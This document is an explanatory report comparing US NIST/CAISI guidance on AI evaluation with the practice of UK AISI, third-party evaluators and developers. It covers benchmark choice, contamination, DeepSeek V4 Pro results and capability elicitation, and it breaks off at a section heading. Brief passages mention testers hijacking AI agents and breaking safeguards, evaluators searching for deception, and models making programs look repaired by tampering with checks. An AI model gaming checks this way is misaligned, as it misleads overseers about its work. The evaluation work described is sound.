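# US government guidance on AI evaluation compared with the practice of other evaluators

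## The US guidance and the evaluators it is compared with

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Companies run them before they release a model. Governments run them to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and buyers run them to choose between products. In the United States, much of the official advice on evaluation comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST traces its AI evaluation work to the late 1960s, when its staff began measuring automated fingerprint identification systems, and it counts hundreds of evaluations since.

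A small office within NIST now deals with the most capable models. From June 2025 until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its main guidance on testing language models dates from that time. CAISI also tests models itself, so its guidance can be compared with its own practice as well as that of other evaluators. The guidance is voluntary, so it can become a standard only if evaluators adopt it or if they already worked that way before CAISI wrote it down. In the second case, the guidance has changed less than it seems.

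### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose an agency's objective is to find out whether a language model can repair faulty software without human help. The agency may want to know the best the model can do in expert hands, or what an ordinary programmer would typically get from it, and these call for different tests. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman list how to separate best-case, worst-case and average performance as one of the field's open questions.

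Next the agency picks a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each task might consist of a broken program and a description of the fault, and the model might earn a point if its repaired version passes checks it cannot see. The benchmark stands in for the ability, sometimes badly. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Keller and colleagues give the example of mathematics, where evaluators measure how accurately a model answers maths problems and then make claims about its mathematical reasoning. In the program repair benchmark, a high score would reflect memory if the model had seen the published repairs during training.

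The protocol fixes the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts, the tools, and the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write during a task. A language model by itself only produces text. It needs a scaffold to open a file, run a program, or retry after an error. The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model, so the score measures the model and scaffold together. Many evaluators spend much of their time adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the results reflect what the model can do. This is usually called capability elicitation, though CAISI calls it performance optimisation.

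The evaluator then runs the model on every task, often several times, because a model can succeed at one attempt and fail at the next. Software records every input, output and action in a transcript. Evaluators read the transcripts to find out whether a task was broken, whether the model refused to try, or whether it made a program appear repaired by tampering with the checks.

In the analysis, the evaluator turns passes and failures into numbers. A model that repairs 120 of 200 programs scores 60%, but it could easily have scored 55% or 65% on another 200 programs of the same sort, and readers need to know that. The last step is the report. Keller and colleagues complain that reports from developers and researchers often lack details readers need to judge validity, and that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars.

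CAISI combines these six steps into three groups of practices. Others divide the middle of the process more finely. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) has separate sub-sections for designing the protocol and experimenting with elicitation, writing the code, running the evaluation while tracking results, and debugging it. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government AI institutes cooperate. Its division seems closer to how a testing team divides its time.

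### CAISI's history and mandate

The Biden administration set up the office as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. NIST also lists tests of unreleased models, run jointly with the British institute, among the office's early work.

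In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, which the Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page describes as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". FedScoop read the new name as a turn away from "safety" but found the office's primary role more or less unchanged. Lutnick promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's guidance had never been binding. In slides from the same month, NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would stay inside NIST and be industry's main point of contact with the government for testing.

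The office changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because an executive order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new term refers to the same technology as the old one. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US medical research agency, keeps the existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. "SI-driven" in a NIST title from November 2026 can therefore be read as "AI-driven".

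On NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the mandate has six parts. The office is to:

- develop guidelines and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
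- assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors;
- coordinate with other agencies on methods and tests;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and help to secure US dominance of international standards.

Little of this is new. The 2025 version was reprinted by SSTI, an American organisation that follows science and technology policy. Its first task differs mainly in saying "AI" instead of "SI" and in naming NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in the standards work. The sixth task matters to any discussion of an emerging standard because it directs the office that writes the guidance to see American standards prevail. When foreign institutes adopt the office's vocabulary, they may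 do so partly for diplomatic reasons as well as for the quality of the advice.

CAISI is very small for an office with that list of duties. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The office also lost two directors in 2026. The government fired the first within days of hiring him in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. ABC News also cites two anonymous former officials who described a recent request that the office report informally to the White House. In August Congress began asking why the office had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. The halt in publication seems to affect model tests more than guidance, since NIST issued two new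 drafts in the sixteen days after that story appeared.

### Who tests, with what access and for whom

In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) divided CAISI's tests into four kinds. Staff measure general capabilities in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. They assess abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology that have both peaceful and hostile uses. They produce "rapid-fire" evaluations of new Chinese models, and they attack AI agents to see how easily an outsider can hijack them. Under memoranda of understanding, developers give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release, and waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards. CAISI reports the results to the developers in confidence and passes findings to national security officials, so much of what it learns was never meant for the public. It also chairs a taskforce with the departments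 of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

CAISI does not need a Chinese company's permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's files, and no developer can ask for the result to stay private. That may be part of why Chinese models are so prominent in the office's published work.

The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, a few months before Lutnick renamed the US institute. Its job is to tell ministers and security officials what the most advanced models could do if misused or out of control. It too depends on developers' consent for early access to models. Its funding lets it do more original research than the US institute, and it publishes research and software for other testers as well as advice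 for the government.

Third-party evaluators are organizations outside both government and the company whose model they test. METR, a research non-profit in California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for deception and hidden aims in models. For some projects, a developer gives these evaluators access to an unreleased model for a limited period and on conditions. For others, they use the same public interface as any customer. They write both for the developer that gave them access and for outside readers who want a second opinion, and these audiences sometimes want different things from a report.

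Developers have by far the best access to their models. They can test unfinished versions, remove the safeguards, read internal reasoning that outsiders may never see, and repeat a test as often as their resources allow. They use the results to decide whether to release a model and which protections it needs, then publish a system card, which accompanies the model and reports its tests and safeguards. Customers, regulators, journalists and investors also use system cards, so developers have more to gain than other evaluators from presenting the results favorably.

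Many disagreements over method follow from these positions. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to try as hard to elicit it as a determined attacker would. An office ranking Chinese models against American ones needs above all to test every model the same way, even if some then perform below their best. A third party with a few weeks of access may have to drop tests that the developer and the office would both call essential.

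The four groups also have ties to one another. CAISI has research agreements with METR, Scale AI, RAND and SecureBio, among others. NIST's briefing lists the benefits of such agreements, which include access to private benchmarks and the sharing of versions that CAISI has improved. When CAISI and METR test in similar ways, it may be because they exchanged materials rather than because of a guidance document.

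### The documents

NIST has published its advice in pieces, most of them still drafts.

| Document | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | January 2025 | Second public draft; comments closed 15 March 2025 | How developers should manage the risk of misuse |
| NIST AI 800-2 | 30 January 2026 | Initial public draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 | Automated benchmark evaluations of language models |
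| NIST AI 800-3 | 19 February 2026 | Published report | Statistical models for benchmark results |
| NIST AI 800-4 | By March 2026 | Published report | Monitoring of AI systems after deployment |
| NIST AI 200-2 | 7 August 2026 | Initial public draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 | The TEVV-Athlon framework |
| NIST SP 2400-102 | 9 November 2026 | Initial public draft; comments open to 18 December 2026 | Terms for attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them |
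| NIST SP 2400-801 | 24 November 2026 | Initial public draft; comments open to 22 February 2027 | Measuring how much AI helps people to do a task |

The series began under the US AI Safety Institute with 800-1, which NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) addresses to developers. NIST AI 800-2 is the document closest to the ordinary work of an evaluator. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement of the draft, CAISI names technical staff at developers, deployers and third-party evaluators as the main audience. The practices fall into three groups, with a glossary added:

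1. defining the objective and selecting benchmarks;
2. implementing and running the evaluation;
3. analysing and reporting the results.

CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and says they suit organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. It promised later guidance on other types of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) begins to provide this for experiments with human participants.

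Two details in the announcement affect how much influence the draft can be credited with. CAISI bases the practices partly on its experience of testing models with leading US AI organisations, so some of the advice may simply describe what those organisations already did. It also asks commenters which practices are "emerging" and which are "existing best practices". This suggests that CAISI lacks a clear picture of the field. CAISI does not plan to publish the feedback, so outsiders mostly see what commenters post themselves. One example is Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted on the last day of the comment period, which presents its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents.

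NIST appears neither to have finalised 800-2 nor to have renumbered it. As of 5 December 2026, NIST's list of AI news includes no final version, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the TEVV-Athlon draft. The international network's July 2026 document is better evidence, since it still links to the initial draft. NIST has meanwhile opened a new series, SP 2400, and moved at least one older line of work into it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), which has one co-author from UK AISI, continues the AI 100-2 series, which NIST now calls "historical", under the number 2400-102. By that pattern, 800-1 should become 2400-801, but NIST has given that number to the uplift draft, so it is unclear what number 800-2 would get.

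NIST AI 800-3 is narrower and more technical. CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which they call generalized accuracy. They illustrate the difference with 22 models and three well-known benchmarks (NIST's announcement, *New Report*).

In NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an organisation instead designs its own assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and "Athlon" seems to come from "decathlon". The design has four stages, which Corporate Compliance Insights lists as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The result is a set of Events and Tools for testing the organisation's system. These supply data on Blocks,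 which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. A hospital considering a note-taking assistant might stage mock consultations as an Event and collect data on whether the assistant records drug doses correctly.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the body that coordinates private standards in the United States, presents this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. Corporate Compliance Insights likewise warns against treating the framework as an exam to pass, and cites the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. This is sensible advice for the hospital, but two hospitals that both follow the framework faithfully can get results that no one can compare. Within seven months, NIST has published both NIST AI 800-2, which calls for consistent practices, and the TEVV-Athlon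 draft, which calls for tailored ones.

### What "voluntary" means and what counts as agreement

No law requires evaluators to use any of these documents, and CAISI has attached no audit, certificate or penalty to them. Its testing agreements are also voluntary. ABC News contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests vehicles, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. CAISI can test an unreleased model if the developer agrees, but it has recently published less about its tests and cannot prescribe anything. The US has long preferred this arrangement, and a January 2026 contractor's report for NIST refers to the country's "private sector-led approach" to standards. Voluntary guidance can still become binding when someone else, such as a government buyer, writes it into a contract.

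When evaluators are not required to follow a standard, their agreement is the sign that one exists. They can agree on terms, on methods or on reporting results in a form that others can compare, and agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the others.

Wording is the easiest point of comparison to check and the least informative. CAISI's "performance optimisation" and other evaluators' "capability elicitation" are different names for much the same work. Evaluators also use the same term for different things, which misleads more people. Two reports may both give "accuracy" when one figure is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and the other is generalized accuracy. This difference can alter a conclusion. In CAISI's data on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly by the first measure but not by the second.

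Evaluators agree in method when they all look for tasks that a model may have seen in training, give the model suitable tools, repeat the runs and read the transcripts. Documents alone cannot establish this agreement, because an organisation may endorse a practice and skip it when a deadline is close, or follow it for years without citing NIST. The evidence has to come from protocols, code and published records of tests.

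Making results comparable requires still more. Two careful teams can test the same model on the same benchmark with defensible methods and report different scores because one allowed ten times the token budget or built a better scaffold. To compare the scores, a reader would need the same model version, the same tasks and scoring rule, test conditions that either match or differ in ways whose effect on scores has been measured, and an estimate of uncertainty from each team. Keller and colleagues still list how to compare and combine results from different evaluations as an open question.

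## Choosing benchmarks

Two evaluators can reach different conclusions about a model because they chose different benchmarks, even if both ran their tests well. That happened in spring 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's results put the model about level with American systems released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests, and CAISI did not accuse DeepSeek of misreporting a score.

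### Objectives and selection in the guidance

In NIST AI 800-2, CAISI asks evaluators to define the purpose of an evaluation (Practice 1.1) and to select benchmarks that serve it (Practice 1.2). Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that an objective should cover how someone will use the results and which ability the evaluator wants to measure. For each benchmark, evaluators should write down what it measures and whether it does so directly or through a proxy. CAISI considers automated benchmarks a good fit for tasks that are structured, stable over time and easy to verify, but a weaker fit where quality is a matter of opinion or a person works alongside the model.

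The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which builds on NIST AI 800-2, breaks the choice of benchmark into separate checks. Suppose an agency wants to use AI to repair software and has found a public benchmark of faulty programs. Its staff should start by reading some of the tasks. If the agency maintains decades-old payroll programs and the benchmark consists of faults in modern web software, the benchmark at best measures a related skill. The staff then need other evidence, such as expert opinion, that a system with a good score would also do well on payroll programs.

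The staff should next consider difficulty, because a test that every model passes or every model fails cannot distinguish between them. A score of 10% means little until someone has measured how well human programmers do. The benchmark should have enough tasks to detect the differences the agency cares about, and enough variety that a quirk shared by some tasks does not determine the result. The staff should also consider whether a model has trained on the benchmark's contents or format (contamination), since it may then score higher than it would on unseen tasks. Finally, they need to know how much labour and computing the test requires, whether it works with every model on their list, and whether other evaluators have published results on it.

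Few benchmarks do well on all of these checks. Because a famous benchmark is widely known, it has many published results, but its tasks have probably reached the training data. Keeping a benchmark secret avoids this problem but leaves the agency with nothing to compare its results with. Evaluators who have decided to automate will also look for tests that a program can score, which biases the choice towards abilities that can be scored that way. The Network recommends treating automation as a separate design decision and checking a sample of automatic scores against human judgements.

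The Network limits its advice to evaluations that already exist. CAISI also builds its own, including two of the nine it ran on DeepSeek V4.

### The suite for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested the model in April and published the results on 1 May. The nine benchmarks covered five domains. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges from an Arizona State University training platform. In each challenge, the player has to break into a prepared program. SWE-Bench Verified uses real bugs from open-source software. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a working command-line tool in a different programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. FrontierScience, which OpenAI built, combines science olympiad problems with open-ended questions like those in doctoral research. The other four are GPQA-Diamond and three mathematics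 competitions.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek's gap to GPT-5.5, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% | 39 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% | 34 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% | 7 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% | 33 |
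| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% | 6 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | 5 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% | 3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |

Most of the gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 comes from three of the nine benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 trails by an average of 35 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but by an average of only four on the other six, where it scores slightly higher than Opus 4.6.

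Grouping the benchmarks into domains adds to the effect. When CAISI combined the scores into one estimate of ability, it weighted each domain equally and divided that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. Under this rule, if only these nine benchmarks are counted, the three tests with large gaps get half of the total weight, while the three mathematics competitions share a fifth. This is defensible, since the three competitions measure much the same thing, but it means that the estimate depends a good deal on the decision to include one abstract reasoning test and three mathematics tests.

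An older CAISI evaluation gives a rough idea of what would have happened with an older suite. In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and included GPT-5 for comparison. Four of the eight capability benchmarks in that suite were still in use for DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek V4 scores higher than GPT-5 did on all of them:

- 74% against 63% on SWE-Bench Verified;
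- 90% against 87% on GPQA;
- 96% against 92% on SMT 2025;
- 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME.

Small differences are not very reliable, because CAISI may have changed its settings in the meantime. Still, the finding of a tie with GPT-5 seems to depend heavily on the benchmarks CAISI added after December.

### Why those three

Contamination is the most obvious possible explanation for DeepSeek V4's uneven results. CAISI describes ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench as held-out and uncontaminated, and DeepSeek V4 does badly on both. The largest gap, however, is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI does not list as held-out and whose challenges come from an existing training platform. DeepSeek V4's score there is also partly an estimate, because CAISI used a statistical model to calculate it from a subset of the challenges.

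The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 varies across benchmarks partly because some are easier than others. On the mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 has almost no room to pull ahead because DeepSeek V4 already scores 96%. But difficulty doesn't explain the small gap on FrontierScience, where no model scores above 79% and DeepSeek V4 is only five points behind.

DeepSeek may also have trained its model on the kinds of task found in well-known benchmarks, but not on the test questions themselves. The model would then have real skills that do not extend far beyond those kinds of task. For a buyer, this is very different from memorisation, because a company that needs help with competition-style mathematics would get the performance the score indicated. CAISI's results do not distinguish between the two explanations. Evaluators could try to tell them apart by writing new questions in the style of a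 public benchmark and checking whether the score drops.

CAISI committed to its suite in advance, so it could not drop the tests on which DeepSeek V4 did well. This is a good safeguard, and one that developers usually don't offer when they choose which results to announce. It would be stronger if CAISI had published the list before testing or explained how it chose the benchmarks. Between December and April, CAISI removed four benchmarks and added five, and it gave no reasons in either of its two write-ups. The commitment also does not cover how the results are presented. In the chart comparing DeepSeek's results with its own, CAISI includes only those benchmarks from its suite on which DeepSeek V4 lags. A reader who looks at the chart but not the table will think the model is weaker than it is.

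DeepSeek's figures may well be accurate too. CAISI reproduced the company's result on GPQA-Diamond, mainly to check that its own copy of the model was working properly. In its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI (2026) lists the developer's own results among its sources, alongside its independent tests. The office therefore treats self-reported scores as usable evidence, although they don't include the results the developer chose to leave out.

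### Private tests and how to check them

Only CAISI and any partners it shares PortBench with can check it for faulty tasks, rerun it, or see whether its mix of programming languages favors some models. In May, CAISI described the benchmark in one sentence and promised a detailed description later. It is also unclear what DeepSeek V4's 44% score means. In the note under its table, CAISI describes the scores as percentages of tasks solved, but elsewhere it says PortBench has continuous scoring, which would allow partial credit.

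This matters more because CAISI's mandate includes promoting American interests. There is no sign that CAISI tilted PortBench against Chinese models, but readers have to take that on trust, even though its stated aims for evaluation, in NIST's announcement of the 800-2 draft, include transparency and reproducibility as well as validity.

The argument against public benchmarks is that they stop measuring the skill they were designed to test. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the answers, so a model can learn the answers without anyone intending it. A developer can also train on the tasks deliberately. An outsider usually cannot tell whether either has happened. Being able to inspect a benchmark is of little use to the agency with the payroll programs if the benchmark no longer measures the skill.

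Both arguments are right. Secrecy protects the meaning of a score but makes it harder to verify, so the practical question is how much checking a private test can allow. ARC-AGI-2 allows more than PortBench because a separate foundation owns it and can run it on other models. But it is also less secret, since "semi-private" means that a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks. The scores are still not exactly comparable, because CAISI took the mean across tasks and the foundation's official method is different.

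Testing can expose a private benchmark. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud hardware under its own control, so it did not need to send DeepSeek the tasks. A closed model such as GPT-5.5 normally runs on servers that its developer controls or rents, so testing it means sending the tasks there. Unless CAISI arranged special protection, PortBench may now be more exposed to American developers than to Chinese ones. That would not affect the May results, but it could affect later rounds.

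CAISI could let a second evaluator run PortBench, perhaps under an existing research agreement. If a partner such as METR tested the same models and published its ranking, that would answer much of the objection without releasing any tasks. CAISI could also publish a few sample tasks, or the whole set after replacing it.

### NIST's blind tests

Another part of NIST shares the choice of benchmarks with participants. In July 2026 its Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which scores models on data that their developers have never seen. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot access, together with a meaningful task to perform on it, and model providers submit a model. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment, applies the same metrics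 to all of them, and posts the scores with measures of uncertainty on a public leaderboard.

AITE's first three tests concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. NIST describes all three as image analysis. AITE was tiny at launch, with results from only one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks and datasets, but has set a date only for the start of testing.

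AITE deals with part of the objection to PortBench, although the general public still cannot inspect the data. Someone outside NIST supplies each dataset, knows what is in it and wants a useful answer, so at least one other party could notice a bad test. A laboratory that needs images of quantum dots sorted can also easily explain why the benchmark is relevant.

AITE would be weak as a national standard because it is voluntary on both sides, so a company that expects a poor result can stay away. The results are also narrow. NIST warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though it hopes that many more tests will make some generalisation possible. For now, AITE can help the laboratory choose a model, but it does little to show how far behind Chinese models are.

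### Tests that have become too easy

Keeping a benchmark private does not stop it from saturating. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably separate the best models. It analyzed leaderboard data on 60 benchmarks and found that a benchmark's age and scale were strong predictors of saturation, while private test sets made little difference. This makes sense if models are really improving, because a better model will eventually solve hard tasks it has never seen. Keeping a test private helps with contamination, but evaluators can do little about saturation except find harder tests.

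CAISI has been inconsistent in avoiding saturated benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, all seven models in its December 2025 table scored between 85.5% and 90.2%, and CAISI had dropped the test by the following April. But it kept two mathematics competitions and added a third, PUMaC, on which the four models in its May table scored between 93% and 96%. Old tests can be worth keeping for comparison with older models, even though they contribute almost nothing to a ranking of the newest ones. That reason does not apply to a new test that is already saturated.

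UK AISI supplies public benchmarks to other testers through Inspect, its evaluation software, and builds its own tasks, including simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In an assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with UK AISI, CAISI reported results on ExploitBench, which uses milestones to record how far a model gets in developing a working attack. Milestones keep a test useful for longer because they can separate two weak models before either completes a task and still let stronger models score higher. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks as of June 2026.

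Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of models, uses several suites of increasing difficulty. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the first suite contains bounded technical tasks, the second has multi-stage attack scenarios, and the third consists of open-ended searches for vulnerabilities in real targets. GLM-5.2 did best on the first. When one suite becomes too easy for a model, Irregular can still use the next. Although both evaluators followed the advice on difficulty, Irregular's results cannot be compared or combined with the ExploitBench score for the same model, because the tasks and scoring are different.

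For developers, a saturated test is a bigger problem when it concerns dangerous abilities. If a model fails an easy test of hacking skills, its developer has some reason to think that the model could not do serious harm. Once the model passes nearly every task, the developer loses that reassurance and has to find a harder test, bring in experts, or assume that the model has the ability and protect it accordingly.

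Developers also write some of the replacement tests, which raises doubts about using them to rank competitors. OpenAI's FrontierScience is the only benchmark in CAISI's May table on which GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Opus scored higher on the other seven benchmarks used to test both models. The two-point margin on FrontierScience could easily be chance, and OpenAI may have done nothing to favour its own models. Even so, an evaluator who wants a ranking that everyone accepts would do better to rely on tests from organisations whose own models are not being ranked.

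### Objectives other than capability

All these choices assume that the evaluator wants to know how capable a model is. In the introduction to NIST AI 800-2, as quoted by Princeton University researchers, CAISI says the draft "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", although many of the practices also suit measuring other properties, such as robustness. Two of the public comments on the draft object to this focus.

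The first comment letter came from 18 civil-rights and civil-society organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed it. The Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on a trial of the draft. The Alliance used the draft to test whether several language models showed racial bias when recommending houses to buyers, including by "steering" them towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. It concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure and why. An evaluator who defined these poorly could follow every later practice and still miss the discrimination.

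The coalition wants Practice 1.1 to cover two kinds of discrimination in systems intended for high-stakes fields such as housing, lending or employment. Disparate treatment occurs when a model gives different answers to people who differ only in a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact occurs when outcomes are worse for one group even if the model treats everyone by the same rule. Under Practice 1.2, evaluators would document whether their benchmarks can detect such differences. The coalition also wants legal and compliance staff to help set evaluation objectives, and asks NIST to fund benchmarks for these fields because existing ones were not made to find this kind of harm.

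I find the central point hard to dispute, because a model could get a perfect score on a benchmark of factual questions about housing and still send Black and white buyers with the same budget to different neighbourhoods. The coalition's specific requests are weaker. It repeatedly asks NIST to make things mandatory, which a voluntary guide cannot do. Its request about contamination, which refers to Practice 1.2.4c, is about coverage. The coalition worries that a model may look fair because a benchmark tests too few kinds of discrimination, and keeping the questions secret would not help with that. The Alliance's experience with automatic scoring is more useful to other evaluators. When its staff checked the raw data by hand, they found invented facts and broken prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

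Researchers at Princeton University want reliability added to the objectives. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that reliability had improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. For Practice 1.2, they recommend choosing benchmarks that let an evaluator repeat a task, reword its instructions, ask the model how confident it is, and specify actions it must not take. This is an easier request for CAISI to accept, since NIST already treats reliability as fundamental in its risk management framework.

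The civil-rights proposals face more political resistance. In its March 2026 briefing, NIST says the White House's AI Action Plan instructs it to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from that same framework. The coalition bases its argument on anti-discrimination law rather than on diversity, equity and inclusion, but an office with those instructions seems unlikely to make measuring racial disparities a standard objective.

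CAISI uses a benchmark for a similar purpose, so it cannot easily say that such questions are beyond what benchmarks can measure. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI asked the model the same questions in four languages and counted how often the answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. They matched about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. An evaluator could test housing advice in a similar way, by changing only the buyer's race and counting how often the recommended neighbourhood changes.

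## Getting a model to show what it can do

A model's benchmark score depends on the conditions under which it attempts the tasks, as well as on the tasks themselves. *More compute, more capability* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the best models of mid-2026, when allowed 2.5 million tokens per hacking task, had an 80% chance of completing work that takes a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, this estimated "time horizon" rose to about 14 hours. UK AISI had earlier estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out, so the larger budget raised it by as much as about thirteen months of progress would. The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one because the longest task in the suite, as UK AISI noted in May, takes a person 12 hours.

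### What moves the score

Better tools and scaffolds can raise a model's score. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists other ways to raise performance without retraining. An evaluator can prompt the model to break the task into parts, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise one another's work. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques helped as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

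Some settings are easier to overlook. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and more effort usually raises both the score and the cost. Temperature controls how random the output is, though answers vary a little even at zero. The same open-weight model may also perform noticeably differently on two hosts, because one may store its weights at lower precision to save memory or reduce how much text it can take in at once.

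Safeguards also lower scores. If a model refuses to analyse malicious software, an automatic scorer records a failure, even if the model could have done the analysis.

### Comparing models and finding their limits

The ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes three principles of protocol design from NIST AI 800-2, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". Results should be comparable across models, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

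The first two principles can conflict. Suppose model A repairs programs well from a one-line instruction, while model B does well only if the prompt includes a worked example. A wins if both models get only the one-line instruction, but the two might tie if B also gets the example. An agency whose staff will type one-line requests should rely on the first result, while a ministry that wants to know whether B could help an attacker should rely on the second, because a determined attacker will find the prompt that works.

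The Network handles the conflict by treating scoring and generation differently. Evaluators should always score every model's output by the same criteria, but how far they standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

UK AISI wrote its protocol mainly to answer the ministry's question. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising elicitation experiments across the institute and published the result in July 2025. Researchers have to choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and establish a baseline so that they know what the tuning added. They keep test data out of the tuning and report failed ideas as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The checklist also includes fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help.

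UK AISI also uses elicitation to estimate what different attackers could do. A well-funded team of specialists and a beginner with a laptop would get different results from the same model because they differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. It is therefore useful to know what scores less capable attackers could reach, as well as the highest score an expert could reach.

The American and British advice therefore differs more in emphasis than in technique. UK AISI wants to avoid underestimating danger. NIST AI 800-2 is for a wider audience that includes companies choosing a product, many of which care about typical performance. The Network's definition fits both, since it requires only elicitation to a level relevant to the question.

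Elicitation is hard to standardise. UK AISI calls it "part science, part craft" and says that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. Record-keeping is a better candidate for a standard than specific prompts, and the Network asks evaluators to write down each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

### Splitting the tasks

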